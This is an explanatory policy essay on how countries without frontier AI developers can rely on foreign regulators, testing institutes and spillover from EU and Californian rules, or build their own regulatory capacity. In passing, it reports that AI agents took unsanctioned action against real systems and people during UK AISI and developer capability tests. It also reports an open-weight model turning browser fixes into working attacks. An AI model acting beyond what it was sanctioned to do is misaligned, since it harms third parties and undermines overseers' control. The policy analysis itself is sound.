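# Regulating frontier AI: relying on foreign regulators or building national capacity

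## What does it mean to rely on a foreign regulator, and what is regulatory capacity?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A few companies train them, most of them in the United States and China, but people use them nearly everywhere. The government of a country with none of these companies still has to decide what to do about the risks. It can rely on other countries' regulators and testers, build its own expertise, institutions and legal powers, or do some of both. Most of the practical difficulty is in deciding how to combine the two.

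A *developer* is the company that trains a frontier model. Its *home state* is the country where it has its headquarters and whose law binds it most directly. A *receiving country* is one where people use frontier models but no frontier developer has its headquarters. In the literature, *middle powers* are the receiving countries, along with the EU, that have enough market size, expertise or regional influence to affect how models are governed.

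Laws often define "frontier" models by the amount of computation used to train them. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, used that threshold to decide which countries host a frontier developer. They classed France and Canada as receiving countries, although Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there, because outside estimates put both companies below the threshold. A receiving country therefore need not be technically weak, but it lacks legal control at the point where a model acquires its abilities. Schwab and colleagues point out that these abilities arise in training and pass into every product built on the model, and that a regulator who examines a single application may never see them.

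### Six functions

It helps to divide the regulation of frontier AI into six jobs, because different institutions, in different countries, can do them.

1. **Setting the standard**: writing down what a developer or user must do and how much risk is too much.
2. **Obtaining information and access**: getting the developer's documents, and permission to run the model, preferably before the public can.
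3. **Testing**: finding out what the model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold.
4. **Deciding**: settling whether people may sell or use the model, and on what conditions.
5. **Enforcing**: detecting breaches and punishing them.
6. **Responding to incidents**: containing harm after something has gone wrong, and finding out why.

Medicines regulators divide their work in a similar way. A 2020 draft of *Good reliance practices*, the World Health Organization's guidance on using other regulators' work, lists eight functions, from authorising clinical trials to inspecting factories, and allows countries to rely on foreign authorities in any of them. It also advises countries to concentrate their own effort on what no foreign authority can do for them, such as monitoring side effects among their own patients.

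A hypothetical case shows how the division works for AI. An American developer is about to release a new model. A country of nine million people, with no developer of its own, expects its hospitals and banks to start using the model within weeks. A year earlier, its ministry copied the EU's wording on risk assessment into national guidance instead of drafting its own standard. The developer gives early access to the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, but not to the smaller country. UK AISI tests whether the model can break into computer networks and, with the developer's agreement, sends the ministry a summary. The country's own team of six could not have repeated that work. Once the model is on sale, the team buys an ordinary subscription and checks how the model answers medical questions in the national language, which UK AISI had no reason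 to test.

The health ministry then has to decide, and it allows hospitals to use the model for letters and records but not for sorting emergency patients. One hospital ignores the ban, and the health inspectorate fines it. The inspectorate could not easily have fined the developer, which has no office or assets in the country. Two months later, criminals use the model to attack a regional power company. The national cyber team restores the network, but the record of what the attackers typed is on the developer's servers, and the team has to ask for it.

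This country took its standard and most of its testing from abroad. It kept the decision and enforcement against local users, but could do only part of the incident response alone. The quality of its decision still depended on the foreign evidence. If the developer had refused to let UK AISI share the summary, the health ministry would still have had to say yes or no to the hospitals, but with less information.

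The invented country is fairly typical in what and whom it regulates. Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied address how people use a system nearly four times as often as what it can do. Duties mostly fall on firms that deploy, buy or host AI, because existing agencies already supervised those firms for other reasons.

### From passive benefit to full national regulation

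At one end of the range is passive benefit, where a government does nothing and its citizens get whatever protection other countries' rules happen to give them. For example, a developer that adds a safeguard to comply with a foreign law may keep it in the version it sells everywhere. The receiving country has no say in what protection it gets.

A national authority practises reliance when it deliberately uses another body's work. The most careful definitions come from medical product regulation. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026) uses the WHO's definition, in which an authority gives significant weight to another body's assessment in reaching its own decision and remains responsible for that decision. In Singapore, for example, a manufacturer whose device is already approved by a foreign regulator on the country's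 list can send the Health Sciences Authority proof of that approval and a summary of the technical file. The authority then does a shortened review, but it can ask for more information and makes the final decision on registration.

Under recognition, the authority goes further and accepts a foreign regulator's decision as sufficient, without making a fresh assessment. WHO treats recognition as a special, more formal kind of reliance, but for AI policy it is useful to distinguish the two because they differ in who answers for the decision. If Singapore registers a faulty device after a shortened review, the Singaporean authority made the mistake and has to explain it. Under recognition, a foreign agency judged the product, and that agency answers to its own government. The national authority can answer only for choosing to trust that agency.

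The medical guidance suggests that recognition still takes money and expertise. IMDRF says recognition should rest on evidence that the foreign regulator's requirements are enough to meet the national ones, and somebody has to be able to judge that evidence. WHO adds that recognition usually needs binding legal provisions, and that mutual recognition, where each side accepts the other's decisions, can take considerable time and money because each must first show that its system is equivalent to the other's. The product must also be the same, which for a medicine means the same composition, strength and manufacturing process. The equivalent for an AI model is less clear, since a developer can alter the model or its safeguards after the test.

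In pooled work, which medical regulators call work-sharing, a country takes part in the assessment itself. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, one audit of a manufacturer satisfies the relevant requirements of all the participating authorities, which jointly approve and check the organisations that do the audits. Authorities outside the group can also rely on the audit reports.

Full national regulation is the far end of the range, where the country performs all six functions itself. Few governments would want this for every model, and a receiving country that tried it would still be regulating companies whose headquarters, staff and computers are abroad. A government can also choose different points on the range for different functions, as the invented country did.

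### Regulatory capacity

Regulatory capacity is what a state needs in order to make and enforce its own decisions. The term owes a good deal to two political scientists, David Bach and Abraham Newman, who wanted to know why some large economies get the rest of the world to adopt their rules and others do not. The usual answer was market size. Bach and Newman (2005), in *Even Giants Need a Club*, argued that a large market gives a government only latent power, and that it needs the ability to write, monitor and enforce rules at home before it can use that power abroad. They split the ability into three parts:

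- **Expertise**: trained staff, money and experience, enough to spot a problem, design a remedy and check that it works.
- **Coherence**: clear authority in one place, so that agencies do not compete to set the policy.
- **Sanctioning authority**: legal power to punish, by fines, by public censure or by shutting a firm out of the market.

Multiplying expertise, coherence and sanctions, instead of adding them, means that a zero on any one gives zero capacity overall. With invented scores, an agency at 0.5 on all three has a capacity of 0.125. An agency at 0.9 on expertise and coherence but 0.1 on sanctions has less, 0.081, because it has almost no power to punish.

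They point out that between 1983 and 1991, the US securities market fell from almost five times the size of the main European ones to less than twice, just as American regulators were starting to press their securities rules on other countries. If market size determined influence, American influence should have faded, but it did not. From the late 1990s the ratio settled at around two and a half, yet Europe began to win concessions. For instance, US regulators had to revise domestic rules after failing to meet the equivalence standard in a 2002 EU law on financial conglomerates. Bach and Newman (2007) traced the EU's growing influence over data privacy and finance to the growth of regulatory institutions inside Europe.

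Two industries are limited evidence for a general theory, and both histories concern very large markets. They do not show that a country of nine million could change a frontier developer's behaviour by hiring well and passing a good statute. Bach and Newman never claimed that capacity could substitute for market size. But their three parts of capacity describe what any agency needs to act on its own judgement, and the idea is useful to a receiving country in that more modest sense.

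*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the three parts to the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, and finds them uneven. The planned fines were heavy, but the expertise was harder to judge because one clause required training data to be "free of errors and complete", which is close to technically impossible. The same work also warns about sanctions that are rarely enforced. Ireland's data protection authority is largely responsible for enforcing EU privacy law against the large American technology companies, because they have their European headquarters there. It has ample legal power, and its annual budget grew from 9 million euros in 2016 to 23 million in 2022. Even so, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties reported in 2021 that 98 percent of the major cases referred to the data protection authority remained unresolved, including for the foreign authorities that depended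 on it to act.

For frontier AI, regulatory capacity should include a fourth part, access to models. A medicines agency with good chemists can buy a drug and analyse it, but before release a frontier model usually exists only on computers that the developer controls, so even the best evaluators cannot test it without the developer's permission. After release, anyone can buy a subscription and test the model's outputs, but not examine its internal workings. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone with enough hardware can download and examine them. Access is worth treating separately from sanctioning authority because, although a state with strong enough powers can compel it, UK AISI has obtained it without any such power.

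### Why a testing institute is not a regulator

*Achieving Regulatory Excellence* (2016) defines regulators as public institutions that implement and enforce laws or policies to steer what people and organisations do. An AI security institute has a different role. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of the body now called UK AISI, states that the institute is not a regulator. It evaluates models, does research and shares information through channels that companies join voluntarily. It does not certify any model as safe and is not responsible for release decisions.

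Bach and Newman multiply the components of regulatory capacity, so an institute without legal powers scores zero, however good its staff. That is fair only if the institute works alone. Its findings can inform a ministry, a procurement office or a regulator that does have powers, and developers may well be more open with testers who cannot fine them. The risk is that a government sets up an institute and assumes that it has therefore regulated AI. In July 2026 UK AISI recorded nineteen occasions, over ten evaluation runs, on which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people. It could publish that finding, but only another body could have issued a binding order to a developer.

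Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their sample lacked the power to act on its findings, and that only 22 percent of the provisions they mapped were in binding law. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study of British AI policy, proposes a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development to close this gap in the UK.

The same limit applies to a country that depends on a testing institute abroad. The country can rely on the institute's findings, but the institute has made no decision for it to recognise.

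### The authorities on offer in late 2026

US federal bodies have the most direct power over American developers. But the policy writer Anton Leicht, as cited by Schwab and colleagues, thinks that no international instrument can bind a federal government that regards control of domestic AI as a strategic necessity. California's Senate Bill 53 imposes duties related to catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents. Of the twenty jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues surveyed, only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, though Leicht considers its enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. UK AISI can offer test findings and technical advice as long as developers keep granting it access, but it cannot make binding decisions. China's authorities have the most direct power over Chinese developers, but *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* noted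 in 2022 that many global companies already sold a different product inside China, so an assessment made there may not apply to the version used abroad.

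## Where are the leading developers, and what can their home governments control?

Nearly every frontier developer has its headquarters in the United States or China. Schwab and colleagues identified these companies using a threshold of 10^26 operations, which can only be applied roughly because the largest developers do not publish how much computation they use and outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models and hardware, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, used 6.6 × 10^25 operations and that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max used 1.5 × 10^25. The group marks both estimates as speculative, but if they are right, both models fall below the threshold. A model below it may therefore still have been among the best of its time.

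Other figures cover more than the frontier. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts "notable" models from a list that Epoch's staff compile by hand. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) gives a later count from the same list. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate where AI chips have gone, and Epoch AI has separate data on who owns them.

| Figure | What it counts | United States | China | Others |
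|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models of 2025, Stanford HAI | Models on the list on 12 February 2026, by country of the authors' institutions | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5; Canada, France, Hong Kong and the UK 1 each |
| Notable models of 2025, Brookings | The same list some months later, according to South Korea's science ministry | 59 | 35 | South Korea 8 |
| AI computing power by location, Epoch AI | Computing power supplied since 2022, by the country where it ended up | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
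| AI computing power by owner, Epoch AI | Share that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held at the end of 2025 | 71% (these five only) | no separate figure | 29% for all other owners, including other American ones |

A model can get onto the list by advancing the state of the art, attracting many citations or having historical importance, so a notable model is not necessarily a frontier one. Brookings, for instance, finds South Korea's results striking for the resources spent but does not rank its models with the best American and Chinese ones. Some models count twice, because the list credits every country where an author's institution is based. The compilers also keep adding older models, which is why the totals for 2025 rose between the two counts. A few companies dominate both counts. In Stanford's figures, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba produced 42 of the 95 notable models.

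The two American hardware percentages measure different things and are nearly equal only by coincidence. A data centre that Microsoft owns in Sweden would add to the second but not the first. China's share is the least certain number in the table, partly because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips with the processing speed of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's total at the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, including chips that Chinese companies use remotely abroad, but this estimate is meant to be accurate only to within an order of magnitude. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a post on the OECD's AI website, put Europe's share at only 5 percent in October 2025.

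The American share also seems to be growing. The United States received 60 to 63 percent of the world's new AI computing power each year from 2022 to 2024, and 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to customs-based estimates from Epoch reported in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*.

### Mistral, Cohere and Google DeepMind

Mistral is most directly subject to French and EU law, and Cohere to Canadian law, but neither company counts as a frontier developer. France could regulate how Mistral trains its models, but that would not affect the stronger American models that French companies also use. Brookings also points to Mistral's growing reliance on two American companies, Nvidia for hardware and Microsoft for financing and customers.

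Cohere announced in April 2026 that it would merge with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. Fortune (2026) described the deal as part of middle powers' search for alternatives to American and Chinese technology. The combined company will have its global headquarters in Toronto and its European headquarters in Germany (BetaKit, *Cohere to acquire Germany's Aleph Alpha in sovereign AI play*), and it will remain Canadian-owned (Hemmadi, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to merge in sovereign AI push*). Canada therefore stays the home state. Germany gets legal authority over an important office, which is useful but much weaker than authority over the company.

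Google DeepMind, by contrast, works at the frontier but is not a British company. Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, for around $500 million in 2014. Chatham House, a London research institute, cites the sale as a case of Britain nurturing a company it could not keep. The laboratory is still based in London, but Epoch AI lists it as an American organisation and Stanford HAI counts its research under Google. This classification is right for regulatory purposes. Britain can apply its laws to the London offices and staff, and may be able to demand documents from them, but the parent company in California makes the final decisions about what Google trains and sells. It could also move sensitive work out of London if British rules became a serious obstacle.

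### What a home state can do, and when

A home state's advantage begins with training, because the company, its staff and usually its computers are within the government's reach. The government can pass laws to require a report on a planned training run, set security standards for it or forbid it. Schwab and colleagues describe receiving countries as having to govern companies that they can neither license nor tax. Their example is sexual imagery of children. A model's training data and safety tuning determine whether it can produce such images, and if it can, people can make them wherever the model is available. A receiving country can prosecute people who make the images, but it had no say in how the model was trained.

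Sometimes the computers a developer uses are in a third country. The host government has authority over the data center, though it may not know what a foreign customer is doing there. ChinaTalk argues that even the US government cannot tell how Chinese companies use rented chips, and that it needs rules requiring cloud companies to identify their customers.

After training a model, a developer may use and test it internally for some time before the public can buy it, and rules on sales are least useful during this period. OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI reported in July 2026 that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action during capability tests. The victims of such an incident could be in a country where nobody has bought the model. That country's rules on product safety and public procurement would not apply, because they depend on somebody selling or using the model there. Its criminal law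 might apply, but the evidence would be on the developer's computers. A thief who copies a model before release can also use it against any country, and may get it without the safeguards that the developer adds for customers.

A country with a big enough market can try to regulate these earlier stages by making sales conditional on how the company trained and tested the model. The company then has a reason to comply only if it wants to sell the model there, so it has none for a model it intends to keep for itself.

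The home government can also delay a model's release or attach conditions to it. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) describes China's system of algorithm filings and security assessments under the Cyberspace Administration of China. A receiving country can bar the model from its own hospitals or banks, but it cannot keep the model from users abroad, including criminals who want to attack those hospitals and banks.

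The interests of the home state and the receiving country may directly conflict over exports. In 2025 the United States required a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then later reversed the decision. In June 2026 a US export directive led Anthropic to suspend two models for all users until the government lifted the directive. Receiving countries can protest or keep a second supplier ready, but they have no general right to buy. Chip controls also have a disadvantage for the home state, because they give the target country a reason to find substitutes. Epoch AI found that Huawei had become the leading source of AI computing power in China after a pause in official Nvidia exports, at least by the chips' rated speed.

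A home state that has all these powers may not use them, or may use them only with its own citizens in mind. American officials have no particular reason to check whether a model gives bad medical advice in Slovenian. Receiving countries that rely on the home state therefore depend on its priorities as well as its competence.

### What receiving countries can bargain with

Receiving countries have things that developers need. These give a government leverage only if it can withhold them, and if losing them would hurt the developer more than losing the developer's models would hurt the country.

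A large market comes closest to meeting both conditions. A regulator can limit a product to certain uses, or keep it out until the company hands over information, in proportion to the problem. Brookings sharply criticizes Europe's habit of regulating instead of building, but accepts that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave. The threat of restricting access weakens as local firms come to depend on the product, because a ban would hurt them too. In a country of nine million people, the threat may be weak from the start, because the developer would lose little revenue by not launching there.

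Chip-making equipment is much harder for the AI industry to replace. Brookings notes that Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography systems, which print circuits onto silicon, along with wafers, specialised materials and the fast memory that AI chips need. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, although Stanford HAI reports that its US expansion began operating in 2025.

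A government is unlikely to use any of this to obtain a safety test. Withholding equipment would slow the production of future chips for every customer, including friendly ones, and would not affect existing models. US export rules also cover some foreign-made equipment that uses American technology, so the supplier's government does not have sole control over it. Washington could retaliate by putting conditions on chip licences, tightening cloud contracts or using security relationships to apply pressure. Brookings lists these possibilities and advises against using the supply chain as a weapon. The equipment is probably more useful as a deterrent, because it gives the United States a reason not to cut its suppliers off from AI.

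Chatham House is more hopeful about energy. It thinks power supply could plausibly be the main constraint on AI by 2030, and that energy may give middle powers their greatest potential leverage. The Gulf states have cheap fossil fuels, while Canada, Finland and Sweden have cool climates that reduce the energy a data centre needs.

Most countries that host data centres seem to have limited leverage over developers. A developer that dislikes one host's conditions can often go to another, and the United States already has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. Hosts also need imported chips. Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, which leaves it exposed to American export decisions. A host's best opportunity to set conditions comes before it grants the permits and the power connection,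 when it could ask for computing time for its own evaluators or access to the models that the company intends to run there.

Talent is the weakest of these in a negotiation. According to the OECD post, 87 of the world's 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The figure therefore includes people from other countries who now work in the United States or China. Governments cannot withhold researchers, who choose their own jobs, but they can try to hire them, and that may be getting easier. Stanford HAI found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen 89 percent since 2017, with most of the recent fall in the last year. Researchers would be most valuable to a country that hires them as staff for a national testing body.

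Tran argues that skilled middle powers can also gain influence from their position between the two superpowers. South Korea, Singapore and India can delay commitments, align selectively with each side, and offer certification or audits that both might trust. This argument concerns diplomatic influence and does not show that any of the three has changed how a developer trains or releases a model.

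The room for this kind of hedging may also be shrinking. Brookings discusses a draft US State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains with 24 signatories. According to Reuters, the department tells recipients in the draft that they cannot belong to both Pax Silica and "duplicative" initiatives whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. The wording is broad enough that it could cover a group of middle powers as well as a Chinese-led organisation.

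Market access is therefore the only practical source of pressure that most receiving countries have, and a small country would need to use it together with others.

### Open-weight models and the Chinese regulator

Open-weight models avoid some of these difficulties because a government can test them without asking permission. Its experts can try the model in the national language and remove the safeguards to find out what a criminal could do with it. If a hospital runs the model on its own computers, the organisation responsible for its use is inside the country and fully subject to national law.

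The home state loses control of a model once its weights are published, because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. A later fix protects only those who choose to install it. Tran notes that the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration has endorsed restricting access to some models' weights if the government judges that the risks of wide availability outweigh the benefits. Such restrictions have to come before publication to do much good, and only the home state can impose them.

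Chatham House considers relying on foreign open models much better than relying on closed ones, but still a form of dependence. A country can keep running a model it has already downloaded, but the developer may not release the weights of the next one. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3-235B in July 2025, but Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, from March 2026, as available only through an online interface.

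The best open-weight models are not far behind the closed ones. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 they have trailed by an average of four months on its index of general capability, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026. The four-month estimate may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, whose questions are not available to developers. But it also warns that private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose technical faults can make the models look worse than they are.

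Despite this uncertainty, if testers find in January that a closed model can do something dangerous, a government should plan for the possibility that a downloadable model will be able to do it by summer. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is already capable enough to cause harm. Epoch tested it on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each.

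Most leading Chinese companies release their best models openly, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, although American companies publish some open-weight models too. A receiving country cannot infer from China's rules that the Chinese authorities have already checked these models for dangers to foreign users. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to services for the public in mainland China and exclude companies that develop the technology without offering such a service. Posting a model's weights for foreigners to download does not by itself bring a company under those measures. If the company also runs a domestic service, the regulator's assessment concerns that service, and some of the measures' requirements are political, such as upholding "core socialist values".

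Receiving countries therefore need another source of assurance for Chinese open-weight models, but it does not have to be their own laboratory. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a market commentary, mentions a joint US–British assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The assessment found that Kimi K3 was well below the newest American models in cyber capabilities. A government that doubts such a result can download the model and repeat the test.

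## What protection does a country get from other countries' rules without acting itself?

A government that does nothing itself depends partly on *regulatory spillover*, the effect of one jurisdiction's rules on how companies behave elsewhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the EU's version the Brussels effect. It works in four steps:

1. A jurisdiction with a large market sets a rule that is stricter than the rules elsewhere.
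2. A developer decides that the market is worth keeping and makes a version of its product that complies.
3. The developer compares the cost of selling that version everywhere with the cost of keeping a second version for other markets.
4. If one version is cheaper, customers in countries without the rule get the compliant product too.

The protection costs the receiving country nothing, but it can disappear without warning if the developer's costs change.

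### One version or two

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung expected parts of the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act to affect products outside the EU, particularly those of large American technology companies. The draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models, but they thought developers might still build EU requirements into such models so that products based on them would comply by default.

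Their account of the costs can be put as an inequality. A developer that already has an EU-compliant version will sell it in the rest of the world if

C + L < D + I + V

C is the cost of complying for customers outside the EU, such as extra staff or computing, and L is the revenue lost there because the compliant product is more expensive or less useful. L can be negative, because some foreign buyers take EU compliance as a sign of quality. On the other side, D is the cost of developing and maintaining a second version, I is the cost of working out which customers should get which version, and V is the cost of documenting the second version separately.

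Suppose the EU required developers to remove papers on making viruses more dangerous from their training data. Training a second model on the full data might cost a developer $300 million, while selling the filtered model outside Europe might lose it $20 million (all figures here are invented). The developer would sell the filtered model everywhere. Now suppose the EU required a filter that screens each request for signs of hacking. Running it outside Europe might cost $30 million a year in computing and lost business from annoyed customers, while switching it off for non-European accounts might cost $3 million. On cost alone, the developer would switch it off for those accounts.

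Siegmann and Anderljung expect companies to be more likely to offer a single product if two versions would have to separate near the start of development, which they call early forking. Late forks are cheap. Tesla, for example, used a software update to restrict Autopilot in Europe after the rules there changed, and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

Factors other than cost also affect whether companies apply EU rules worldwide. Google, Facebook and other large companies did so with the EU's voluntary code on online hate speech. Siegmann and Anderljung think this kind of coordination is easier in an industry with few firms, because no company is then at a disadvantage. Frontier AI is such an industry. But strict rules may lead a company to launch in other markets first, so a country that relies on the EU's rules could get a model before the developer has finished the work they require.

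### Copying a law is a separate matter

Other governments may also copy the EU's law. Siegmann and Anderljung call this a *de jure* Brussels effect, to distinguish it from the *de facto* effect on products. But a government that copies the law is acting itself, and it must enforce the law to get much protection from it.

Few countries have copied the EU's AI rules so far. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington policy institute CEPA, identifies Peru as the exception, with two European-style AI laws, and reports that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Analysts doubt that Peru has the oversight to make its laws work. The lack of copying is little evidence about products, since a developer can sell its EU-compliant model in a country with no AI law. More plausibly, compliant products make copying easier, because a copied law adds less to the costs of companies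 that already comply everywhere and gives them less reason to oppose it.

### Does EU compliance change the model or only the documents?

Bradford's theory requires what she calls non-divisibility. *Brussels effect or experimentalism* explains that a firm meets this condition when it cannot separate its EU supply from its supply to other markets, or can do so only at disproportionate cost. People disagree about whether AI meets the condition.

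Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard, argued in April 2026 that AI compliance is mostly divisible, meaning a company can meet one market's rules without applying them elsewhere. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his case, companies rebuilt their data storage and processing systems to comply with the EU's privacy law, and then had no economic reason to keep weaker ones elsewhere. With AI, a company can sell the same trained model everywhere but give European customers the full risk assessments and disclosures and everyone else the legal minimum. This is cheap because the expensive part, building the model, is already done.

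M. V. Iradukunda had argued the opposite in an October 2025 post for the ILINA Program, an African AI safety research organisation. Iradukunda reasoned that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself rather than to products built with it, and that customising the model for each market would cost too much, so the code becomes the global baseline for the companies that sign it.

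They disagree less than it seems, because Christoph makes an exception for frontier models. He accepts that rules on reducing risk may eventually force changes to these models, and that the EU could influence practice if it specifies the changes early enough. Anton Leicht, who is generally sceptical of European influence, also thinks it infeasible to develop wholly separate AI products for the EU market (*How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*). The remaining practical question is which duties in the code change a frontier model.

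Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) points out that the code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, and that developers that do not sign it are still bound by the Act. The code's safety chapter covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The chapter requires a developer to assess those risks and, if it finds them unacceptable, to reduce them and assess the model again. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives examples of suitable measures, which differ a good deal in how much they protect people outside the EU.

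Training data is filtered early in development, so a company that wanted to filter it for only some markets would have to train separate models. A country that does not act itself will therefore usually benefit from filtering done to meet another country's rules. It is even more likely to benefit from security measures. The EU code's examples include protecting unreleased model parameters and guarding against insiders. A company cannot limit this protection to Europeans, because a stolen model is equally dangerous to everyone.

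Staged access, where a developer gives a few trusted users a model before the general public, is much easier to divide by region. A company could make European customers wait and give everyone else access on the first day. The same goes for a filter outside the model that checks its inputs and outputs. Iradukunda is right that the code regulates models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that the safety chapter is relevant only to providers of models and not to AI systems. But this legal distinction is about who has the duty, and it does not mean that every measure the company takes is built into the model's parameters.

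EU evaluation rules can protect users in other countries, depending on how the developer responds to the results. The developer must complete a full risk assessment before placing the model on the EU market and run lighter tests throughout the model's life. If a test leads the developer to retrain the model, users everywhere probably get the improved version, but if it leads only to a warning in a document, they may never hear of it.

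Countries outside the EU do not receive the documents that developers file with the EU AI Office, the European Commission's body for overseeing these models. The developer gives the office an unredacted copy of its safety framework within five business days of confirming it, and reports on each model's risks and safeguards. EU confidentiality rules protect these documents. The Code of Practice asks for public summaries only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers give more general technical documentation to the AI Office on request and to companies building on the model within 14 days, but publishing it is only recommended.

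An earlier article, *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026), proposes making the documents more useful abroad by having the AI Office require a standard summary of each evaluation. The summary would state which version of the model the evaluators tested, what access they had, how they tried to draw out the model's abilities, which statistical tests they used and which hazards they covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then judge whether the test was good enough without repeating it. Without a common format, Christoph expects a developer to end up preparing five different packages for five regulators. The proposal would help countries whose regulators can understand such a summary and are allowed to see it, but a country without such staff would gain little.

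It is hard to tell how much the code has changed what companies do. The Act's enforcement framework became active only on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act*, and Leicht expects developers to enlist the US government whenever a requirement becomes burdensome. The code also may not be the reason a company has a safeguard. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a draft of the code with what leading companies had already committed to or were doing voluntarily. Where the two overlap, foreign users would have had the safeguard anyway, though the code may stop a company from abandoning it later.

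There is good reason to expect foreign rules on training and security to protect people in other countries, but little reason to expect the same from rules on measures that a company can switch on or off by customer location. Many safeguards against misuse can be switched this way, so a government should not assume that its citizens get the European level of protection just because they use a model with the same name.

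### What California and New York give foreigners

California's Senate Bill 53 has applied since January 2026. Schwab and colleagues note that its central terms, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", have no direct counterparts in the EU regime. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute, in a single incident, to more than $1 billion in damage or to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, whether or not they are Californian.

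People in other countries, including government officials, can read whatever California's law makes developers publish as soon as it appears. A large developer must post a safety framework on its website, explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks and protects its unreleased models. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and describes the role of outside evaluators. The developer may leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

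The published framework also has some legal force, because California's attorney general can seek penalties if a large developer does not follow it. If the developer commits in its framework to a safeguard for every copy of a model, the threat of penalties also helps protect users abroad. But the law largely lets developers choose their own safeguards, so weak commitments give those users little protection.

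The confidential filings go to California's Office of Emergency Services. Developers must report critical safety incidents to it, normally within 15 days, and large developers must also send regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Those summaries would be valuable to other countries, because a model can cause harm abroad before it goes on sale. Both kinds of filing are exempt from the state's public records law. The office may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the law requiring the filings does not mention foreign governments. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report of anonymised, combined information. A country whose power company was attacked could learn from the report that a similar incident had happened elsewhere, but not where, and perhaps not until a year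 later.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, makes a similar division. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive these reports and publish an annual report. The shorter deadline is useful to officials in New York, but it helps other countries only if those officials warn them or if it makes developers investigate faster.

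Some events may not reach any authority. A 2026 comparison of SB 53 with the EU's AI Act by Gomez and colleagues, cited by Schwab and colleagues, found no duty to report near misses and no mechanism for combining related incidents that are each too small to report.

Leicht doubts that the transparency in the EU's code adds much to what SB 53 already provides. He is probably right for a country that doesn't act itself, because the more detailed European reports are confidential, while the Californian ones are published online. But the EU's rules cover more models. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the EU's, so if Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's training compute is correct, a model of that size would fall under the EU's rules for systemic risk but not under California's for frontier models.

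### Free public knowledge

Governments can also use research that others fund and publish. The broadest example is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the British government published in February. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, led about a hundred experts in reviewing the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it carries and how well safeguards work. Schwab and colleagues cite it on the risk that new models will help people make chemical or biological weapons. A small country could not have produced this review alone, but can download it for free.

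Other sources are more specific. UK AISI has published guidance on testing safeguards against misuse, and in August 2026 it published a report on a security incident of its own. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, publishes its test results and in May issued a report on frontier risks. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. MLCommons, an industry consortium, has released AILuminate, a safety benchmark that covers twelve categories of hazard.

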